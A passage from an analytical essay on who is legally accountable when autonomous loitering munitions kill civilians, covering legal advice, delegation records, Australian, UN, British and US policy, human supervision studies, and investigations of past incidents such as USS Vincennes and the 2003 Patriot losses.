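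Article 32 makes an exception for a mistake of law that removes the mental element of the crime. This could matter for disproportionate attacks, because the court's *Elements of Crimes*, which helps judges interpret the statute, requires the accused to have judged that the harm would be clearly excessive. In the heavy-traffic version, the colonel might know that the munitions would probably kill two or three civilians, but honestly accept the adviser's opinion that this was not excessive. That would be a fairly strong defence, but it would fail if the colonel had told the adviser to expect 20 vehicles when the staff had warned of 200.

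A state is responsible for its military lawyers as it is for its other officers, so a legal adviser's mistake does not excuse the state. The adviser may face professional discipline for careless work, but carelessness alone would not be a war crime.

### When the commander ignores sound advice

Rejecting legal advice is not a crime in itself. Advisers can be too cautious, and a colonel who overrules one to carry out a lawful attack has not broken the law of armed conflict.

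If the attack was unlawful, the advice becomes evidence. Under British doctrine, advisers should keep a record, even if only in a notebook. Suppose the adviser recorded warning the colonel of two mistaken attacks and recommending an hour's wait. The colonel could hardly deny knowing about the danger, and a court that accepted recklessness as sufficient for guilt would find it easier to convict. But the International Criminal Court seems to require virtual certainty, and an 87 per cent risk would still fall short of that, even with the warning.

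This might tempt a commander not to ask for legal advice. The colonel would gain little by avoiding a legal opinion, because ignorance of the law is seldom a defence. Not learning the facts that come with the opinion might make a conviction less likely, but would fall short of appropriate care.

### When the adviser knowingly approves an unlawful attack

An adviser who helps a commander commit a war crime can be guilty of aiding it. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda generally required that the assistance had a substantial effect on the crime and that the helper knew it would help. The Rome Statute is stricter, because under Article 25(3)(c) the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An adviser who approved an attack on civilians only to please the commander might therefore be guilty under the tribunals' test but not under Article 25(3)(c). A prosecutor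 at the International Criminal Court could also use Article 25(3)(d), which covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group, knowing what the group intends.

Courts have convicted military lawyers. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Rudolf Lehmann, the head of the German high command's legal department, partly for helping to draft a decree that shielded soldiers from prosecution for crimes against Soviet civilians. Lehmann was more like an adviser who writes criminal rules of engagement than one who gives bad advice over the radio.

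An adviser who deceived a colonel would be harder to convict. Suppose the adviser believes that the expected deaths are clearly excessive but assures the colonel that they are not. If the colonel honestly believes this, the colonel may have committed no crime, so the adviser would have no crime to aid. The Rome Statute would allow a prosecutor to argue that the adviser committed the crime through the colonel, even if the colonel is innocent. But the prosecutor would have to show that the adviser controlled the colonel's act, and the colonel was free to reject the advice. National military law might offer a simpler charge, such as dereliction of duty.

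### Changes to American military lawyers since 2025

Advice is of little use to a commander if the adviser is afraid to give unwelcome opinions. American law forbids officers and defence officials from interfering with military lawyers' independent advice. Critics think the Trump administration has weakened that independence in practice.

In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force. Defense One's *Hegseth orders 'ruthless' review of JAGs* (2026) reports that he also fired the Navy's, but according to Zachary West, the Navy's top lawyer had retired early. Hegseth called the dismissed officers "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". Congress has since required the secretary to report any such removal, and the reason for it, within five days after it takes effect.

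The administration also approved temporarily transferring up to 600 military lawyers to work as immigration judges, and sent dozens more to prosecute civilians. Republican lawmakers removed a proposed limit on such postings in June 2026 (Novelly, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*, 2026). A bipartisan proposal would have Congress's audit office study how the postings affect readiness and morale (Novelly, *Congress wants answers on Pentagon's use of military lawyers in civilian jobs*, 2026).

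Hegseth says he wants to give commanders more legal support. A memo he signed on 11 March, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), cites duplicated work, unclear lines of responsibility and a shortage of judge advocates for combat. (The Department of War is the Pentagon's new name for the Department of Defense.) The memo recommends that judge advocates handle military justice and the law of armed conflict, while civilian lawyers under each service's general counsel take over matters such as acquisition and real estate. It requires the services to preserve judge advocates' statutory independence. It would also let the services' top lawyers be considered for three-star rank, which their predecessors held until 2025.

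Some critics accept part of this reasoning. Aaron Brynildson, a former judge advocate, told Defense One that clearer lines of responsibility were needed, but hoped the Pentagon would move military lawyers closer to commanders rather than reduce their number. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, called Hegseth's message hypocritical because Hegseth was still sending judge advocates to do civilian work. An unnamed insider suspected that the real purpose was to shift decisions to the general counsels, who are political appointees.

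The available figures show a slight rise in the number of uniformed lawyers. The Air Force had 1,236 judge advocates in late 2025, about nine more than a year earlier, and the Navy had about 1,030, up from about 1,000. But the Navy's civilian legal staff fell from about 700 to 550, and the Army gave no figures. The judge advocate totals may also include lawyers on loan to immigration courts, so they do not measure how many were available to advise commanders.

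The proposed division of work could cause problems for autonomous weapons, because buying them is an acquisition matter but deciding whether they can distinguish a truck from a missile launcher involves the law of armed conflict. The memo's list of tasks does not mention weapons reviews. If civilian lawyers handled the purchase and judge advocates advised on the attack, someone would have to make sure that the weapons' limits and test results reached the judge advocates.

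In May 2026 Hegseth announced that a panel under the Pentagon's general counsel would conduct a broader review of the military legal system. He had earlier disbanded a 13-member independent panel that reported to Congress, according to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026). Just Security's *Armed Forces Need Military Justice Review Panel* objects that he controls the new panel and that the Pentagon has not published the results of the March review. A Pentagon headline of 4 November, in Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026), still described a review as "forthcoming".

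None of this proves that advisers in the field have changed their advice. The services' top lawyers do not normally advise field commanders on combat operations, so replacing them does not directly change the advice the colonel gets. The more plausible danger is that junior lawyers will soften their conclusions to protect their careers. The colonel would then bear much of the risk, because a reassuring opinion is usually a poor defence for a commander who knows the facts.

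## Delegating to subordinates and recording who is accountable

After the legal adviser has finished, the colonel gives the major authority to release the munitions. If one of them kills a truck driver, both officers will have to answer for the death, but for different decisions. An inquiry can separate those decisions much more easily if somebody wrote down what the colonel allowed and what the major knew.

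### Australia's Accountable Officer

Australia has unusually explicit rules on this. They are in the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), which the department released in March 2026. They cover AI for both combat and support work. For each function that uses AI, an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, must answer for its actions, decisions and outcomes. The main rules are:

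- Nobody can transfer accountability to a technology.
- Accountable Officers may delegate authority and responsibilities down the chain of command, but they remain accountable, and someone must document the delegation.
- When a system moves to a new stage of its life, for example from acquisition into service, the Accountable Officer changes, and someone must document the transfer of accountability.
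- All officials remain accountable for their own decisions and contributions at every stage.

Accountability stays with an officer who delegates but moves when a system enters service, because it depends on who keeps power over the system. The colonel can cancel the major's authority at any time before launch, so it makes sense for the colonel to remain accountable. An official who has left the munitions programme can no longer order a new test or withdraw the stock, so it would make little sense to hold that person accountable for next year's faults.

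Under the last rule, officials remain accountable for their past decisions after they change jobs. Suppose one official runs the purchase of the munitions and accepts a test report in March. A second official takes over when the munitions enter service in July, engineers update the software in September, and a munition kills the driver in October. The second official must explain why the updated munitions were in service, and the first must still explain why they accepted the test report.

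The same reasoning would apply during a mission. If another colonel takes command 20 minutes into the search, that colonel becomes accountable for deciding whether to recall the munitions, while the first colonel remains accountable for authorising their release.

### Where the Australian rules are unclear

The biggest uncertainty is who the Accountable Officer would be during an attack. A footnote gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples. These people provide equipment, make the case for it or approve its design, and would not normally command an attack. The policy also ties delegation to the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013, which is mainly about how officials manage public money and property.

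On one reading, a capability manager at headquarters remains the Accountable Officer while the munitions search. The manager would then have to answer for the truck without having chosen the road or the time, and the colonel would answer only for authorising the release. On another reading, the colonel becomes the Accountable Officer when the unit receives the munitions. This reading is possible because the footnote only lists examples and the policy treats use as a stage in a system's life. However, the colonel can do very little about a fault in the software.

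It would be more sensible to name two people, an official who answers for the condition of the munitions and a commander who answers for each use of them. The policy's definition makes this awkward because it refers to a single official accountable for the capability "in its present state".

The terms are also inconsistent. One page requires officials to document the "transfer of accountability", but another requires them to communicate the risks before "transferring responsibility" to the next Accountable Officer. Since officers can delegate responsibility without losing accountability, a colonel might sign over "responsibility" to the major and wrongly believe that only the major was now accountable.

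There is also no rule for a bad handover. Accountable Officers must document and accept a technology's risks, limitations and controls, but an outgoing officer might leave out a recent update. A fair approach would hold the outgoing officer accountable for the omission, and the incoming officer accountable for not asking obvious questions, such as whether the software had changed since the last test.

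### What states have agreed at the UN

The rule against transferring accountability to machines comes from the guiding principles that states agreed in 2019 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Another of those principles calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. Neither covers the transfer of accountability from one person to another.

The Convention's expert group has since expanded the wording. In the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable "for their decisions" about autonomous weapons. Australia's rules go further by making the Accountable Officer answer for outcomes as well. In the changed-software version, the colonel's decision to launch was reasonable given what the colonel knew. Under the draft, the people who approved the update would still have to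 answer for that decision. The Australian rules also require one official to explain the driver's death, even if every decision looked reasonable.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the rule against transfer to machines. But its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argued that responsibility and accountability can only be meaningful if people have meaningful control over the weapon. This worry is reasonable, because an army could satisfy the rule on paper by naming an officer who had no way to influence what the weapon did.

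The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The day before, Armenia had welcomed a revised draft for keeping human responsibility and accountability, and a responsible human chain of command, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). But the report creates no treaty obligations, and Turkey said for the record that it believes the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards.

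Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that the Convention's review conference in November open negotiations on a treaty. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked the proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

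The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and left open whether it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), although the secretary-general had wanted a binding deal this year. For now, the rule that accountability cannot pass to a machine remains a political commitment. Existing law has much the same effect in practice, because its duties fall on states and people.

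### British, NATO and American wording

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, who oversee how their organisation applies the rules. Like Australia's examples, these are management posts rather than field commands. Under the directive's underlying ethical principles, which date from 2022, anyone due to become accountable for a system should refuse that role unless satisfied that they can exercise enough control for the risks involved. In the invented case, this would allow the major to turn down the munitions if there was no way to recall them.

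The principles for responsible use in NATO's 2021 AI strategy call for "clear human responsibility" so that someone is accountable, but they don't specify who that is or how one officer should hand over to another.

In the United States, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill uses the phrase "ultimate human responsibility". The draft gives this responsibility to both commanders and operators, although "ultimate" suggests a single person. The requirement covers how the military designs and uses a system, so it does not make anyone responsible for the consequences of an attack.

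The draft's practical requirements may do more for accountability than that phrase. According to the Arms Control Association, people must be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control if it fails. The system must also record the data and logic it used to select targets. These records could help show whether the truck was destroyed because of the major's map or the munition's software. The clause is not yet law. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported in early December that Congress was still weighing additions to the annual defence bill.

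The "Accountability" clause of NSPM-11, President Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security, forbids the use of AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and requires respect for Americans' civil liberties and privacy. It makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met". The clause holds commanders accountable only for these obligations, and a commander whose munitions killed a foreign truck driver would not have breached any of them.

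More relevant provisions of the White House memorandum require AI systems to operate in accordance with applicable laws, which would include the law of armed conflict, and require the new version of Directive 3000.09 to ensure that these systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum defines that chain as a succession of "individuals", so a machine cannot be part of it. But the sentence that holds commanders accountable does not cover these provisions. The privacy group EPIC dismisses even the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

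### A handover from the colonel to the major

None of these texts includes a form that the colonel could fill in. A sound handover for the invented case might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authority | The major may release up to 12 munitions, against air-defence vehicles only, and may not pass this authority on. |
| Area | The 30 square kilometres on the attached map. Only the colonel may change the boundary. |
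| Time | First release no earlier than 14:00 and last release no later than 14:20. Each munition searches for at most 40 minutes, and none may search after 15:00, when a nearby school closes. |
| Software | The version that the reviewers approved. The major checks the version number on every munition and does not release any that differ. |
| Known risks | In tests, the munitions mistook 1 civilian vehicle in 100 for a target. The staff expects 20 civilian vehicles, which means about an 18 per cent chance of at least one mistaken attack. Nobody has tested the munitions in fog. |
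| Sources | Names and dates for the test report, the traffic estimate and the legal advice. |
| Reasons to stop | More than 25 civilian vehicles expected, fog, or any doubt about the software. If a munition loses contact, it circles without attacking. |
| What the colonel keeps | Accountability for authorising the attack and setting these limits. The colonel stays within radio contact until 15:00 and can withdraw the authority or order a recall. |
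| Acceptance | The major has read the limits and risks, has had a chance to object, and accepts accountability for deciding whether to release and for staying within the limits. |
| Signatures | Colonel at 13:05, major at 13:15. The authority expires at 15:00, and the major reports by 15:30. |

The entry on time is more detailed than the colonel's original limit of 40 minutes because that limit was ambiguous. If it applied to each munition separately, the major could release one every 10 minutes, so that the last took off after 110 minutes and the search lasted two and a half hours. At the same rate of traffic, about 75 civilian vehicles would pass instead of 20. If each passed under the sensors once, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would rise from 18 to about 53 per cent. A deadline for release alone would not protect the children either, since a munition that took off at 14:55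 could still be searching at 15:35.

The record shows which officer made each decision. If the major doubles the area, the map shows that the colonel never allowed it. If the staff warns of 200 vehicles and the colonel tells the major to go ahead, the colonel has overridden a written limit and would have to explain why. The record cannot correct a false error rate, but the list of sources would lead investigators to the person who supplied that figure.

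The major's signature does not release the colonel from any legal duty, including a superior's duty to prevent and punish subordinates' crimes. If the major had no real chance to refuse, as when signing at 13:59 under a direct order, the signature would mainly show that the major had seen the page.

In an emergency, the officers may not have time to write a full record first. The colonel could give the target type, area, time limit and main risk over the radio, and the major could repeat them back while an operator logged the time. Both officers could complete the record afterwards, provided they marked which parts they had added later.

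### When the major delegates again

If the colonel let the major delegate the authority further, the Accountable Officer would remain just as accountable under the Australian policy, however many people were involved. But the further delegation would make it harder for that officer to know what was happening.

Each officer can pass on only the authority they have received. If the colonel allows 12 munitions, the major can give a captain six munitions and half the area, but cannot extend the time limit. Somebody also has to keep a running total, because the major might give six munitions to each of three captains, which would keep each captain below 12 but let them release 18 together.

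Warnings also tend to get lost as orders are passed down. A captain who hears "six munitions, this area, until 15:00" knows what to attack and where, but not that fog or more than 25 vehicles should stop the mission. Whoever delegates the authority should pass on the whole record with it. The record should also name a successor in case the major is killed or loses contact, or state that the authority then lapses. Lapsing is safer for civilians, but it could leave troops without support during a battle.

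In the final step, a captain might delegate to software that assigns search areas to individual munitions. This is still delegation, because a person has set a machine to act within limits, but the software can't accept responsibility or answer for what follows. The captain would have to account for switching it on, and the officers above the captain for allowing it.

### When an ally built the tool

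In The Cove's example, an Australian commander had 90 seconds to act on a recommendation from an ally's software. The ally's engineers and analysts are not Australian defence officials, so Australia's policy cannot make them accountable. If the policy covers software that runs on an ally's computers, an Australian official must answer for Australia's use of that software.

That official is supposed to document and accept the tool's risks, which is difficult if the ally keeps its training data and test results secret. The official could record the missing information as a risk and restrict how Australian troops use the tool. For instance, troops might use its recommendations to decide where to send a reconnaissance drone but need separate evidence before an attack. An official who approved the tool without knowing its error rate would be formally accountable but could explain very little about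 the decision afterwards.

Accountability is harder still to assign if the colonel lends six of the munitions to an allied major. The colonel can attach conditions to the loan but cannot discipline or try a foreign officer. The major's state answers for its own forces, so the loan is closer to a transfer of accountability than to ordinary delegation. But the colonel would still have to answer for the decision to lend. If the colonel knew that the allied unit ignored limits on civilian traffic, the fact that the troops were foreign would be a poor explanation. Under international law, a state that knowingly helps another state commit an unlawful act can also be responsible for that help.

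In their December 2025 draft, the UN experts told states to refrain from transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed that paragraph in September because some delegations would not accept the treaty-like word "shall", while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Armenia regretted that the revised text did not address the risks of these weapons being transferred or diverted to other users.

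### A new American command for autonomous forces

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Senate committee's draft defence bill would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

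The new command would be a combatant command with "service-like authorities". American armed services such as the Army and Navy recruit, train and equip forces, while combatant commanders use those forces in operations. The new command would also do at least some of the recruiting, training and equipping, roughly as US Special Operations Command already does.

Suppose the new command buys the 12 munitions, trains their operators and lends both to a regional commander, whose colonel authorises the attack. If the munitions hit the truck because of an untested update, the regional commander will blame the new command, which may reply that the colonel chose a busy road. An Australian-style record would help. When the munitions changed hands, the new command would list their faults and recent updates, and the regional commander would accept accountability for how the munitions were used. The new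 command would remain accountable for the updates and training it provided.

A new combatant command needs legislation. If Congress does not provide it, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The secretary can delegate only powers the secretary already has, and under the Australian rule would remain accountable for how others used them. But several separate delegations could be harder to follow than a single law, particularly if the Army kept some authority over the munitions. The milestones Vincent reports include implementation guidance, career fields for robotics and talks with Congress, but no decision on who answers for an attack.

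### Putting the limits into software

A written record can show that the major exceeded the colonel's limits, but it can't prevent it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes records that can enforce such limits, using a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which stores legal instructions in a form that both people and machines can read. The paper applies AULA to Australia's policy.

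The defence department would first enter each AI system in a register. The entry would link the system to the department as legally responsible for it, but the public record would not name the department. An electronic mandate would record the Accountable Officer and the limits of the authority that the officer had delegated. Officials would transfer accountability by signing an amendment, which would go into a tamper-evident log. An officer would delegate by issuing a digital credential that could narrow the limits but never widen them. The design also includes limits for a whole group of systems, which could catch the major who gave out 18 munitions instead of 12.

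A planner would write the mission plan as an ordinary military order and attach a rule to each relevant paragraph. The legal interlock would then check each action against these rules and allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person. For some kinds of attack, the commander and the legal officer might both have to approve.

The paper's worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, where it often loses its radio link. An onboard chip checks every manoeuvre against the plan, with or without a connection. The drone sends back its records when the link returns, and only then can it receive an order cancelling the mission. Likewise, if the colonel withdrew the munitions' authority ten minutes into the search but jamming had cut the link, they could continue under the old plan for another 30 minutes, unless that plan required them to stop attacking as soon as they lost contact.

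How much AULA could help depends on the cause of the danger:

| Version | What the software could check | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic | The staff's traffic estimate against the limit of 25 vehicles | Blocks the release, if someone enters the estimate |
| False rate | Only the false figure in the test report | None |
| Wider area | The search area against the colonel's 30 square kilometres | Blocks the extra area, so the chance of a mistaken attack stays at 18 per cent |
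| Changed software | The munitions' software against the registered version | Blocks the release, unless an official authorised the update |

The interlock would do little about the remaining 18 per cent risk. A rule that allows attacks only on air-defence vehicles depends on correctly identifying the vehicle. If the munition's software misidentifies a truck as a missile launcher, and the interlock relies on that identification, it will classify the attack as complying with the colonel's order.

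*Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges other limits. Badly drafted instructions could cause more harm than they prevent. The log would identify an officer who approved an action without thinking, but would not prevent the approval. Commanders and legal officers would still have to judge distinction and proportionality themselves. The paper leaves the detailed mechanics of the credentials to later work, along with a full analysis of how an attacker might defeat the system, for example by forging or suppressing records.

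There is no field evidence that AULA works. Supercomputer simulations are under way to compare the harm AI agents cause under AULA and under existing controls, but the paper reports no results. Even good results would not show whether a tired colonel could write workable rules before a mission, or whether the interlock would work on a munition under jamming. An army could test the simpler parts first by giving one unit in an exercise a signed form and another an electronic record that blocks any change to the search area, then comparing how often each unit exceeded its limits.

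## Supervision after launch and investigation after harm

Ten minutes after the major releases the 12 munitions, a scout reports refugees in cars and trucks turning onto a road inside the search area. The report could trigger the duty in Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I to cancel or suspend an attack. That duty arises only "if it becomes apparent" that the attack is unlawful, including when the target has special protection, as hospitals do.

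The paragraph does not specify who must call off the attack. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. On that reading, an operator who sees a mistake coming but needs the colonel's permission to abort may be required to do little more than radio for it. An army can close this gap by letting the operator stop any engagement without asking first.

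If jamming cuts the link, nobody can stop the munitions. That alone doesn't make the attack unlawful, since a gun crew can't recall a shell either. But a shell is in the air for perhaps a minute, while the munitions search for 40 minutes, long enough for a quiet road to become busy. An inquiry would so focus on the launch, and ask why the colonel allowed the munitions to keep attacking after losing contact if jamming was likely.

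*Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a thesis on the Dutch army, quotes two government advisory bodies whose definition of autonomous weapons includes the understanding that "an attack, once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention". The 12 munitions would fall outside this definition as long as the recall worked.

A working link to the operator is no help if the munition strikes its chosen target before the operator can react. If that takes only eight seconds, only the munition can break off the attack in time, for instance if a closer image no longer matches an air-defence vehicle. Suppose its camera records a school bus, but the software doesn't recognise it and no person sees the image. A state could argue that the mistake never became apparent to anyone. Accepting this argument would reward armies for buying weapons that send nothing back to their operators, and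 it would be hard to reconcile with the separate duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

### Continuous supervision, recall and automatic expiry

Suppose the staff expected 20 civilian vehicles over the 40 minutes, but the refugees add 180 more, spread evenly over the last 30 minutes. The munitions still misidentify one civilian vehicle in 100 as a target.

| Arrangement | Civilian vehicles exposed | Chance of at least one mistaken attack |
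|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 200 | 87% |
| An operator checks every target and stops 7 mistakes in 10 | 200 | 45% |
| The munitions expire after 20 minutes | 70 | 51% |
| A recall takes effect two minutes after the scout's warning | 18 | 17% |
| Jamming starts at minute 10, and the munitions stop attacking when they lose contact | 5 | 5% |

Continuous supervision is the only arrangement that can save one truck without ending the mission. It needs a working link, an attentive operator and a munition that delays its strike long enough for the operator to respond. With the eight-second delay, the 45 per cent in the table would return to 87 per cent.

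Recall does better here because the danger arrived all at once and somebody saw it. It wouldn't help in the ordinary case, where a single truck resembles a missile launcher and no scout is nearby. Expiry works without a link or a warning, so jamming can't stop it, but it gives no protection until the time runs out, and it also ends missions that are going well. The methods work best together. If the operator checked targets until the recall took effect, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 5 per cent.

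### How well people supervise machines

The table assumes that the operator catches most of the machine's mistakes. Experiments give some reason to doubt this.

In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues published two experiments in which people controlled a simulated armed drone. Participants saw eight pictures for less than a second each, with symbols marking friends and enemies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, which is what guessing would produce. The 558 participants were students and members of the public, not trained operators, and they had little more than a faint memory to weigh against the robot's response.

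Training may help less than hoped. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, and they could ignore the advice or consult other sources. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who received sound advice.

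A larger study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, also from 2024, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with suggestions from either a human analyst or a computer. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. A short course for operators could therefore increase overreliance if it explained what the munitions can do but not how they fail.

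Rare mistakes are also easy to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images similar to luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. The assumption that an operator catches seven mistakes in ten is in line with the second figure. On the quiet road with 4 air-defence vehicles and 20 trucks, about 95 per cent of the munitions' choices would be correct, so an operator who approved everything without looking would nearly always be right.

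The number of munitions also affects how well a person can supervise them. In a 2007 study, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulator in which each redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. With 16 missiles, performance and awareness of the situation dropped sharply. They found that people start to do badly once they are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. Better software has since allowed one person to supervise more machines. In a US military exercise in 2021, one person directed a swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots through missions at an urban training site. Julie Adams and colleagues found that the commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, although the commander still completed the missions.

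Completing a mission is an easier test than catching one wrong target. Twelve munitions seem manageable on these figures. If an operator has to check only the targets the munitions choose, the quiet road would require about four checks in 40 minutes, or one minute of work at 15 seconds each. The operator would be bored rather than overloaded, and would have to become fully alert within seconds for each check.

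### Investigating the truck strike

Before an investigation can begin, somebody has to notice that the munition hit the wrong vehicle. The unit's own report might record only that an air-defence vehicle was destroyed. The New York Times obtained Pentagon files on the air war against Islamic State and found that a 2015 strike in Ramadi had hit a man dragging an "unknown heavy object", which turned out to be a child. Neither that strike nor the other deadly failures the newspaper described led to a finding of wrongdoing.

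The munition that killed the driver destroyed its own memory, so investigators depend on the data it transmitted beforehand. Any munitions that never attacked probably still carry the same software. The army should remove them from the unit at once, before an automatic update overwrites the best evidence.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Images and flight data sent back before impact | The unit, or the manufacturer if the data passes through its servers | What the software took the truck for, and whether the munition was inside the area and time limit |
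| Software on the surviving munitions | The unit | Whether it matches the version that reviewers approved |
| Update history, training images and full test results | The manufacturer, and perhaps the procurement office | Who changed the software, and who knew the true error rate |
| The colonel's order, the map and the handover record | Headquarters | Whether the colonel or the major chose the area |
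| Traffic estimate and the legal adviser's notes | The colonel's staff | Whether the colonel expected 20 vehicles or 200 |
| Screen and radio recordings | The unit | Whether anybody saw the mistake in time to stop it |
| Wreckage, phone videos and witnesses | Local people, police and journalists | What the munition hit and when, independently of the army |

An investigator can infer very little about the cause from the death alone. With 20 vehicles on the road, the chance of exactly one mistaken attack is about 17 per cent if the munitions err once in 100 times, and about 27 per cent if they err once in ten. An investigator who had thought the two error rates equally likely would therefore have only slightly more reason to suspect the software than before. Testing a surviving munition on recorded images of 300 civilian vehicles would be far more informative, because it would make about 3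 mistakes at the lower error rate and about 30 at the higher.

That test doesn't require the manufacturer's help, but finding out who was at fault probably does. American procurement rules generally give the government only restricted rights in software that a company developed at its own expense, so the army may be able to run the program without being entitled to the source code. A buyer who might want training images and internal emails after an accident should secure access to them in the contract. Without such a clause, a prosecutor in the manufacturer's country can usually compel the company to produce them. The driver's family, a foreign court or a UN inquiry would find it much harder to get them, particularly if the government classified the files.

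The manufacturer would also prefer to trace the harm to the army's choice of road, while the army would prefer to trace it to a bad update from the manufacturer. Investigators should therefore get copies of both sides' records, with digital fingerprints that reveal later changes, before either side has finished its own account.

Some questions will remain even if investigators have every file. A screen recording can show that the operator had the truck's picture open for nine seconds, but not how the operator interpreted it. The software may give a score of 0.94 with no reasons that a person could follow. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a human equivalent. As a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all pointed to the same place. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers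 were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. The agreement among his sources had not made them more reliable, but an investigator could ask each person what they had seen.

Schipper's interviews with 11 people in and around the Dutch army suggest that review after use is one of three persistent weaknesses, along with legal reviews before use and the targeting process. He recommends continuous testing and better control of data. However, his interviewees were describing how they expected autonomous weapons to fit their procedures, rather than investigations they had carried out.

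Investigations are also slow. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law is not suited to giving the public quick clarity after an attack kills civilians. In the truck case, the legal answer depends mostly on what the colonel and the major knew, which a video of the wreck can't establish.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and helped the crew assess threats. It could also fire automatically, but in this case the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

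Unusually, the Navy's investigators could check the crew's reports against data that Aegis had recorded. The tapes showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members had reported it descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that the system had worked as designed and that the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, had probably distorted the data under stress. But the design was also partly to blame, because the large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew had to work it out from changing numbers on a smaller screen.

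The recordings showed what had gone wrong more clearly than any witness did, but they didn't lead to any punishment. Fogarty recommended a letter of censure for one officer, and the defence secretary decided against even that. Rogers later received a medal for his period in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

### The Patriot losses, 2003

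The Patriot air-defence system played a much larger part in two friendly-fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing its two crew. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. The Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed, and the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on reacting to threats rather than spotting false alarms, and the battery lacked communications that might have given it a wider view of the airspace.

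On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, reports in his book *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers from standby to "ready" while the system was in automatic mode. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system fired once the launchers were ready.

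A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and noted that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Nobody appears to have faced a court martial over either incident. This seems fair to the soldiers, who acted much as they had been trained to. It also meant that no individual answered for the training or the classification rules.

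### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

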